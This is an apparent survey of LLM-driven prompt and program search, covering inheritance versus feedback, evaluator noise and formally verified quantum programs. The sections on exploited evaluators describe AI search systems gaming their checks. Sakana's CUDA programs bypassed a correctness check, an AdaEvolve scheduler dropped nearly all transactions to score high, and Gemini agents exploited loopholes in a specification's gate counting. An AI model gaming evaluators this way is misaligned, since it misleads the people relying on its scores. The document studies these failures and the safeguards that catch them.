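Without inheritance, the starting prompt fails on the same examples each time, so the model is shown the same four errors every round. With inheritance, the new prompt already handles error types 1 to 4, and the next four replace them on the list. A summary of all twelve types could save at most two rounds.

The real label task also has twelve types, but its examples come in pairs, so the first four failures cover only two types. At two types per round, six perfect rounds would cover all twelve, and the budget allowed seven proposals. Seven of the ten runs with inheritance solved all the search examples, and none of the runs without it did. Real models' new candidates also failed some examples their parents had solved, still solving between 70% and 95% of them on the five tasks with room to improve.

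Measured round by round on those five tasks, accuracy on the search examples follows the same pattern:

| Proposal | No inheritance, four failures | No inheritance, full summary | Inheritance, four failures | Inheritance, full summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.446 | 0.659 | 0.487 | 0.633 |
| 2 | 0.518 | 0.707 | 0.669 | 0.842 |
| 4 | 0.564 | 0.747 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| 7 | 0.587 | 0.767 | 0.971 | 0.956 |

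The full summaries here include the expected answers. Without inheritance, the summary kept its lead throughout, but with inheritance, its lead of 0.173 after the second proposal was gone by the fourth. Yang and Shi therefore recommend summaries for searches of one or two rounds and for candidates written in parallel, where the loop has no time to work through the list.

The contrast between inheritance and feedback is slightly misleading, because inheritance keeps the rules the model has already written and also improves the feedback by exposing new errors. The experiment doesn't fully separate these effects. Inheritance still added 0.139 when both versions received the full summary, which suggests that keeping the text matters by itself. But a summary of three to seven patterns can leave out details that a list of raw failures would include.

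Narrow feedback can lower accuracy when the search keeps returning to the starting program. On the duration task, the model scored 0.633 with no feedback, because it often wrote a general parser. After seeing four failures, it wrote code for those formats and neglected others, and its score fell to 0.562. With inheritance and the same four failures, it scored 0.963.

The content of the feedback mattered too. Random examples did worse than failures in the inheriting loop because correct answers took up some of the four places. On the customer-service task, the first version of the summary scored 0.519, against 0.981 for raw failures. It usually left out the policy that the reply had broken. Asking for the expected answers raised the score to 0.869.

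### One sentence about copying facts

Inheritance preserves only what the proposer writes into the program. This hurt the plain inheriting loop on Banking77, a public set of questions from bank customers. Yang and Shi used 12 of its 77 categories, and the starting prompt named none of them. The loop scored 0.372, compared with 0.664 for GEPA.

Many first edits only changed the formatting. They scored zero, the same as the starting prompt, so the loop rejected them. Two of the ten runs never scored above zero. The final prompts contained 5.6 of the 12 category names on average, compared with 9.0 for GEPA, probably because GEPA's instructions tell the model to put task-specific facts from the feedback into the prompt.

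Yang and Shi added one sentence with the same advice, and accuracy rose from 0.372 to 0.856. The final prompts now named 11.7 categories on average. With the same sentence but no inheritance, accuracy was only 0.317, because every run copied the same four names from the same four failures.

On a second public task, finding errors in translations, the sentence lowered accuracy from 0.653 to 0.592. The starting prompt already listed every possible answer, so the copied details were probably unnecessary text. Yang and Shi wrote the sentence after reading the Banking77 logs, so the large gain comes partly from fixing a known fault and doesn't predict the gain on new tasks.

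### Where GEPA's tokens go

Better feedback can't save much money if most of the budget goes on testing. Yang and Shi counted the tokens that GEPA spent on full tests, on its quick checks and on writing new prompts. Here are the shares for four of the tasks:

| Task | Full tests | Checks on three examples | Writing new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming string types | 67% | 27% | 7% |
| Rewriting dates | 21% | 77% | 2% |
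| Routing support tickets | 45% | 39% | 15% |
| Banking77 | 74% | 18% | 8% |

Across all seven prompt tasks, writing new prompts took 2% to 15% of the tokens. Agrawal and colleagues had already noted that GEPA uses most of its program runs for validation, and suggested using fewer validation examples. GEPA's median total token use was 2.2 to 3.4 times that of the simple inheriting loop, even when GEPA could stop as soon as it had solved every example.

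These are shares of tokens, not of money. If writing prompts took 10% of the tokens but used a model that cost ten times as much per token, it would account for over half of the bill. The search sets also had only 16 to 36 examples. With thousands, testing every candidate in full, as the simple loop does, would be expensive, and GEPA's quick check would save more.

The dates task shows another kind of waste. Its starting prompt was right on 75% of the examples, so three random examples contain no error about 40% of the time. In those cases, GEPA runs the check but finds nothing to fix. *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) avoids this by including at least one failure in every group of examples. The method also lets prompts become parents after only a quick check. Once the archive holds 100 prompts, it tests 20 of them in full and returns the best.

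One of the approach's two versions beat the other methods in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset, using 20 full tests to GEPA's 30. Because the approach had two chances to win each comparison, this is modest evidence that it is better. The result does suggest that a prompt can be a useful parent without first getting a full test.

### Short searches and hidden rules

The size of the inheritance effect depends on how Yang and Shi built their tasks. In six of the seven main tasks, they left important rules or labels out of the starting program, so the model could learn them only from feedback. This design favours a method that collects rules one by one. On the two public tasks outside the main set, inheritance added only 0.088 on average, nearly all of it on Banking77.

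The budgets were also very small. Seven rounds that each show four failures can reveal up to 28 examples, which is enough to cover a set of 24. On a task with hundreds of different errors, a summary might keep its advantage well beyond the fourth round.

The experiment also doesn't show that the best program so far is the best possible parent, because it compared that program only with the starting program. In Agrawal and colleagues' earlier test, GEPA did better when it chose among several parents than when it always revised the top one. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in longer searches. They used four methods, including GEPA, to evolve the harnesses of coding and customer-service agents, and tested the resulting harnesses eight times per task.

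All sixteen final agents lost some tasks that the original agent had solved at least once. One agent's average success rate rose by 5.2 points, but it gained 13 tasks and lost 10. Chance explains part of this. An unchanged agent that solves a task 10% of the time has about a one in four chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts and then failing all of the next eight.

For each combination of benchmark and harness, Wang and colleagues also generated three new versions from each of four agents and compared the average improvements. The highest-scoring agent never led to the largest improvement. This test is somewhat biased against strong agents, because they have less room to improve and a starting score raised by luck makes later gains look smaller. The result is still a reason to keep several parents in a long search, even if a short search can do well enough with only the best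 agent.

### Recording which change moved which score

*Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (Lin, Nian and Fang, 2026) provides the best evidence for richer feedback in a loop where new programs inherit from earlier ones. It adds a record of past edits to AdaEvolve, the open system that adjusts how much it explores. Ordinary code writes the record, so keeping it requires no extra model calls or evaluations.

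The method treats each function and each named constant as a component. After testing a new program *p*′, it compares it with its parent *p* and stores

*C* = {components whose code differs between *p* and *p*′},  Δ = μ(*p*′) − μ(*p*),

where μ is the list of all the measurements that the evaluator returns. The next prompts include the ten most recent records. When the search stalls and a model has to suggest a new strategy, the prompt compares programs with the starting program instead. An edit can make a very good parent worse and still leave the program well ahead of where the search began, so the direction may be worth pursuing.

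Lin and colleagues evolved programs that search a collection of documents. Each program retrieves candidates by keyword and has a language model put them in order, one group (or window) at a time. The score, nDCG@10, is between 0 and 1 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten. One record from a search over biology questions included these values:

| | Parent | New program |
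|---|---|---|
| Documents retrieved | 100 | 50 |
| Documents per window | 15 | 20 |
| Model calls per question | 18 | 1 |
| Best score that any ordering could reach | 0.481 | 0.400 |
| Share of that score achieved | 0.796 | 0.712 |
| Score | 0.383 | 0.285 |

The score is the product of the two rows above it. The score alone would show that the edit failed but not why. The other rows show that both retrieval and ordering got worse. Window size can't affect which documents the program retrieves, so the cut from 100 documents to 50 probably lowered the ceiling. The model still has to infer this, because the record lists all the changes together without separating their effects.

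### Twelve datasets

Lin and colleagues compared their method with plain AdaEvolve on the twelve datasets of BRIGHT, a benchmark for document retrieval that requires reasoning. Each program search ran for 100 iterations, and an open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters both wrote the programs and ordered the documents. On held-out questions, the average score was 0.346 with the records and 0.323 without them, a relative improvement of 7.2%. The starting program scored 0.257.

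The records helped on nine of the twelve datasets, with only three runs on each. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would still lead on at least nine datasets about 15% of the time. About 40% of the total gain came from a single dataset of theorem questions. AdaEvolve's best run there scored 0.494, almost the same as the new method's 0.496, but its other two runs averaged about 0.27. On that dataset, at least, the new method mostly prevented bad runs. Oved and colleagues showed that comparisons based on a few runs can easily rank such systems wrongly, so more runs are needed to confirm the average gain.

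The better programs also used more tokens, 71,800 per question compared with 53,700. When Lin and colleagues included token use in the search's objective, the method scored 0.305 with 12,676 tokens, and AdaEvolve scored 0.296 with 14,243.

An ablation on three of the datasets separated the extra measurements from the record of edits:

| Version | Average held-out score |
|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 0.358 |
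| With the extra measurements | 0.382 |
| With the measurements and the record of edits | 0.403 |

About half of the gain therefore came from showing the model more numbers. The record of edits raised the score on two datasets but lowered it on the third, from 0.635 to 0.613.

### Do the findings conflict?

Both versions in Lin and colleagues' comparison edit earlier programs, so their result is not evidence against inheritance. The narrower disagreement is about extra feedback, which improved a loop that inherits programs on BRIGHT but made no lasting difference in Yang and Shi's tasks.

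The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of feedback contain different information. With a summary, the model sees errors that an inheriting loop would reveal anyway a few rounds later. The loop never records which edits changed which measurements unless someone adds that step.

The problems differ as well. A rule for naming IPv4 addresses rarely affects the rule for dates, so the model can add rules without the history of the search. In a document search, retrieving more documents raises the best achievable score but makes ordering harder and uses more tokens. Lin and colleagues' other tests fit this explanation. On circle packing, which has a single score, the records made almost no difference (2.617 against 2.619). On a signal filter that had to remove noise and still respond quickly, the average rose from 0.651 to 0.698, though one bad AdaEvolve run accounts for much of that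 gap.

BRIGHT also left more room for improvement. Yang and Shi's inheriting loop had solved about 97% of the search examples by the seventh proposal, so no feedback could have added much. On BRIGHT, both methods had nearly stopped improving by the last quarter of the search, with scores still far from 1. AdaEvolve therefore seems unlikely to have closed the gap soon.

Settling the question would require testing both kinds of feedback on the same problems, with and without inherited programs, in searches much longer than eight evaluations.

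## 2025 and 2026: wrong scores, exploited evaluators and formal proof

A program search returns the candidate with the highest score, even if that score is wrong. The score can be wrong because the test is noisy and the candidate was lucky, or because the candidate exploits a flaw in the evaluator without solving the problem (*evaluator exploitation*). Both errors become more likely as the search tries more candidates.

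### The best of 100 equal candidates

Suppose 100 candidates are equally good, and each has an independent 70% chance of getting any question right. On a test of 30 questions, the standard error of a candidate's score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 30) ≈ 0.084,

or 8.4 percentage points. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, which is 21 points here. (The exact figure is 19, because a score can't go above 100%.) The search therefore reports a winner with an accuracy of about 90%, when its true accuracy is 70%.

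The table gives the average size of this error, in percentage points, for tests of two lengths:

| Equal candidates | 30 questions | 300 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.4 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 19.3 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 23.9 | 8.3 |

Noise also makes the search pick worse candidates. Suppose the candidates do differ, with true accuracies that vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 30 questions, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates will look about 22 points better than average but will really be only about 2.5 points better. With 300 questions, it will look about 10 points better and really be about 5.6 points better.

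In a search loop, one lucky score can also keep a mediocre program as a parent, because better programs with more typical scores fail to replace it.

### Agent designs that lost to a majority vote

Gideoni and colleagues found this problem in searches for agent *scaffolds*, programs that call a model several times to answer one question. The questions came from a 30-question version of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each scaffold could call GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, up to ten times per question.

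The researchers compared three ways of searching: ShinkaEvolve, an older system called ADAS, and independent sampling with 50 scaffolds. Each search scored its scaffolds by running them three times on the 2024 questions. The researchers then tested the winner of each search on the 2025 questions. All three winners fell in accuracy by more than 10% and did worse on the test than a simple majority vote over several answers, whose accuracy fell by only about 5%.

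The 2025 questions may have been harder, but this can't explain the whole drop. When the researchers ran the winners ten more times on the *2024* questions, the winners' accuracy was lower than the accuracy recorded during the search. The retest also removed the apparent difference between two of the search methods. A run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat a run of the scaffold found by independent sampling with probability 0.49.

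Testing every scaffold thoroughly would be expensive. One evaluation typically costs $1 to $10, and reducing the standard deviation to half a percentage point would take more than 60 answers per question instead of three. Gideoni and colleagues recommend testing all the scaffolds on a small set, then retesting only the best 20% on a larger one, which costs about half as much as testing them all on the larger set. For final results, they recommend at least 300 answers and a 95% confidence interval.

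They also suggest choosing the winner by its *probability of dominance*, the chance that one run of a scaffold beats one run of each of its rivals. In their example, one scaffold always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but loses 90% of the time. The better choice depends on the use, and someone who will run the scaffold thousands of times may reasonably prefer the higher average.

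With both changes, independent sampling found a scaffold that beat all the earlier winners, so the better evaluation fixed the selection. But the scaffold only did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, which is a very simple design. The 300 answers also come from only 30 different questions. Repeating a question averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but doesn't show how the scaffold would do on other questions.

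### Programs that exploit a flaw

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolves low-level programs for NVIDIA chips, and reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over standard code. Outside programmers soon found that one of the supposedly fast programs was slower than the code it replaced. The company acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some programs avoid the correctness check.

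Mathematical evaluators can have loopholes too. In their study of 67 problems, Georgiev and colleagues found cases where a condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at sample points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, but the evaluator checks only *x* = 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. The function cos(20π*x*) would pass because it equals 1 at all eleven points, although it equals −1 halfway between them. Checking every hundredth would catch this function but not cos(200π*x*).

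A more reliable check uses the function's slope. If the test points are *h* apart, every point between them is within *h*/2 of one. If the slope's magnitude never exceeds *L*, the function can fall by at most *Lh*/2 over that distance, so it never goes below zero if its value is at least *Lh*/2 at every test point. The function cos(20π*x*) fails this check because it would need a value of about 3.1 at each test point, and a cosine never exceeds 1.

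The clearest example comes from the 40-run comparison by Oved and colleagues in September 2026. One of their tasks, from a collection by Cheng and colleagues, was to order database transactions so that they finish as early as possible. There are three workloads of 100 transactions each. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice in the schedule, but not that every transaction appeared. The three systems' best programs were:

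| System | Score | Total finishing time | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

Among the programs compared, the less work a program did, the higher it scored. AdaEvolve's program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload and scored more than four times as high as any earlier result.

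Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this trick. A study with three runs would have had about a 15% chance of including at least one of them. The exploit also raised AdaEvolve's average score to 4,766, compared with 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. If both exploiting runs scored about 21,277, AdaEvolve's other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which would have put it last.

### What each safeguard catches

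Scoring the one-transaction program again would give another very high score, so the cure for noise doesn't work for exploits. The table compares six safeguards on four kinds of failure:

| Safeguard | Lucky score | Missing transactions | Function negative between test points | Overlap within the allowed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring again | Yes | No | No | No |
| Held-out test cases | Yes | No, if the check is the same | Only with different points | No |
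| Exact arithmetic | No | No | No | Yes |
| Staged checks | If a later stage scores again | If a later stage counts transactions | If a later stage checks the slope | If a later stage is exact |
| Reading the program and its output | Rarely | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Formal proof | Only for claims that can be proved | If the theorem requires every transaction | Yes | Yes |

Exact arithmetic matters most when records improve by tiny amounts. Suppose an evaluator for packing 26 circles lets them overlap by up to one millionth. A program can then add half a millionth to every radius, which raises the score by 0.000013. The record rose by only 0.000006 in July 2026, so this program would appear to beat it by about twice that margin without finding a better packing. If the evaluator allowed an error of only one billionth, the same trick would add a thousandth as much.

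Held-out tests are good for catching programs that fit only the cases used in the search. But they lose this value if researchers keep changing the search until the held-out score improves, because the researchers are then selecting on that score too.

Speed measurements also need to be repeated on different types of machine. Repeating them on one machine averages out brief disturbances but won't reveal whether a speed-up depends on that machine. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* examined three tests in which agents try to make existing software faster. It reran the official improved versions for 740 tasks on four types of Google Cloud machine, because the scores can reflect unstable running times as well as real improvements.

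Reading the output takes little effort and would have caught AdaEvolve's schedule immediately. OpenEvolve's schedule is harder to spot because it completed two workloads and dropped about 45 transactions from the third. A line of code that counts the transactions catches both, but someone has to think of adding it, and a surprisingly high score is often the first sign that it's missing.

### When the search also chooses the evaluator

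Staged checks depend on a quick test that agrees reasonably well with the full one. In *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents*, Baskaran, Hebbar and colleagues explain that agents that train machine-learning models can't test every candidate with a full training run because that would take too much compute. The agents therefore use *proxies*, such as shorter training or less data. A weak proxy promotes candidates that look good early and fail later, while a strong one takes too much compute to use widely. If each candidate defines its own test, the scores aren't comparable, so their system keeps the proxy outside the candidates' control.

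DuoDiscover, a system from October 2026, searches for a solution and for a proxy evaluator that could take much less compute than the full one. But the comparisons used to choose a proxy are noisy, so the search may pick one that matches the full evaluator only by chance. Suppose a search compares 100 proxies with the full evaluator on 20 candidates, and none of the proxies is related to real quality. The best of them will still show a correlation of about 0.55 with the full scores.

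A proxy that agrees with the full evaluator at first can also stop agreeing later, because the search moves towards programs that score well on the proxy, and these may differ from the programs used to choose the proxy. For example, if the proxy is a shorter training run, the search may come to favour models that learn quickly and then stop improving.

The risk is manageable if the full evaluator stays fixed and the search can't tamper with it. The full evaluator can regularly test the candidates that the proxy scores highest, along with a few it rejected, to check whether good programs are being lost. The final score should always come from the full evaluator. A bad proxy then wastes time and may hide good solutions, but it can't cause a bad one to be accepted.

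### Proving quantum programs correct

Some programs can't be tested even with unlimited test cases. A quantum program is a sequence of operations on qubits, the quantum version of bits. Conventional computers can simulate small quantum programs and some special larger ones, but a general simulation of *n* qubits may have to track 2*ⁿ* numbers. The quantum computers that could run the most useful programs don't exist yet.

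Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, replaced testing with proof. At Google in November 2026, they had teams of Gemini 4 agents write quantum programs and prove them correct in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. For each problem, the researchers first wrote a specification with gaps for four things:

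1. the program,
2. its claimed cost,
3. a proof that it does what the specification requires,
4. a proof that it costs no more than claimed.

The agents filled the gaps, using Lean's error messages as feedback. For most of the problems, the quantity to minimize was the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, a kind of operation that requires many resources on error-corrected quantum computers.

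The proofs use statements called Hoare triples, which consist of a condition before the program, the program itself and a condition after it. A simple example is

{*x* ≥ 0}  *x* := *x* + 1  {*x* ≥ 1}.

The proof works backwards. For *x* to be at least 1 after the program adds 1, it must be at least 0 beforehand, which the first condition guarantees. In the quantum version, a state can satisfy a condition to a degree between 0 and 1, and the triple guarantees that the final state satisfies the second condition at least as much as the initial state satisfied the first.

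Agents that can edit files could cheat by weakening the theorem, changing a definition or adding a convenient assumption. A separate verifier therefore compared every submission with the original specification. It accepted a submission only if the theorems and definitions were unchanged and the proof used only the permitted assumptions.

| Problem | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
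| Calculating arcsin | over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | over 290 times |
| Energy loss of particles in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| Light-driven chemical reaction | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
| Energy levels of a drug-metabolising enzyme | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

On a fifth problem, searching a list with several queries at once, the new programs needed up to 2.57 times fewer rounds of queries.

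Most of the arcsin gain came without formal proof. The agents first searched among circuits that a conventional computer can test in seconds, which cut the cost to 4.15 × 10⁵, about 1/260 of the earlier figure. They then used Lean to search among circuits that are hard to test, which cut it by another 11%.

The program for the fusion problem, by contrast, uses 4,338 qubits, and proof was essential. Its main idea was to switch from describing the electrons by momentum to describing them by position when calculating the forces between particles. This let it use the rule that at most two electrons can occupy the same grid point, which cut the number of steps by a factor of 12.8, although each step needed 1.42 times as many T gates.

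Checked proofs also let the teams build on one another's work without reviewing it by hand. They shared results through a wiki and discussed unproved ideas at scheduled conferences. On the three physics and chemistry problems, Shirobokov and colleagues attribute an average of 61% of the cost reduction to ideas from within a team, 15% to the wiki and 24% to the conferences. These figures cover the period when both channels were in use. They don't show how well the teams would have done alone, since a team might have found some of the borrowed ideas on its own later.

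### What a proof leaves unchecked

A proof guarantees that the program satisfies the specification, but the specification can be wrong. Some agents found loopholes in it. One loophole was in how the specification counted Toffoli gates, another kind of operation, and exploiting it improved the official score without improving the circuit. The verifier couldn't reject these circuits because their proofs were valid, so researchers and agent teams had to notice the problem and revise the specification.

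The transaction scheduler would have had the same weakness. No transaction appears twice in a schedule with only one transaction, so a proof of that property would have certified AdaEvolve's program.

The reductions in the table also depend on the baseline figures, which the researchers calculated from published work. To make the comparison fairer for the enzyme problem, they added recent improvements to the published method, which roughly halved the baseline figure. The arcsin baseline dates from 2018, and its error of about one millionth was larger than the new program's limit. The larger error favours the old method, but results on a problem that few people have worked on may also be easier to improve.

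For the fusion problem, Lean can confirm that the program simulates the given equations to within the required error, but not that the equations and chosen parameters describe real fuel well enough. People also choose how to measure the resources a program uses. Early quantum computers will probably be limited more by qubits than by operations, so a measure that weights the two equally may favour the wrong program. All three physics and chemistry programs still need far more resources than the first error-corrected machines will have.

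The specification also limits what the agents can find. For the chemical reaction, it required the program to match the earlier method by working on every possible input state, including states that can't occur in nature. For the enzyme, it fixed the mathematical form of the energy calculation, although better forms had produced much of the recent progress on that problem. Shirobokov and colleagues point out that agents can't optimise beyond the specification, so further gains may depend on people choosing better specifications.
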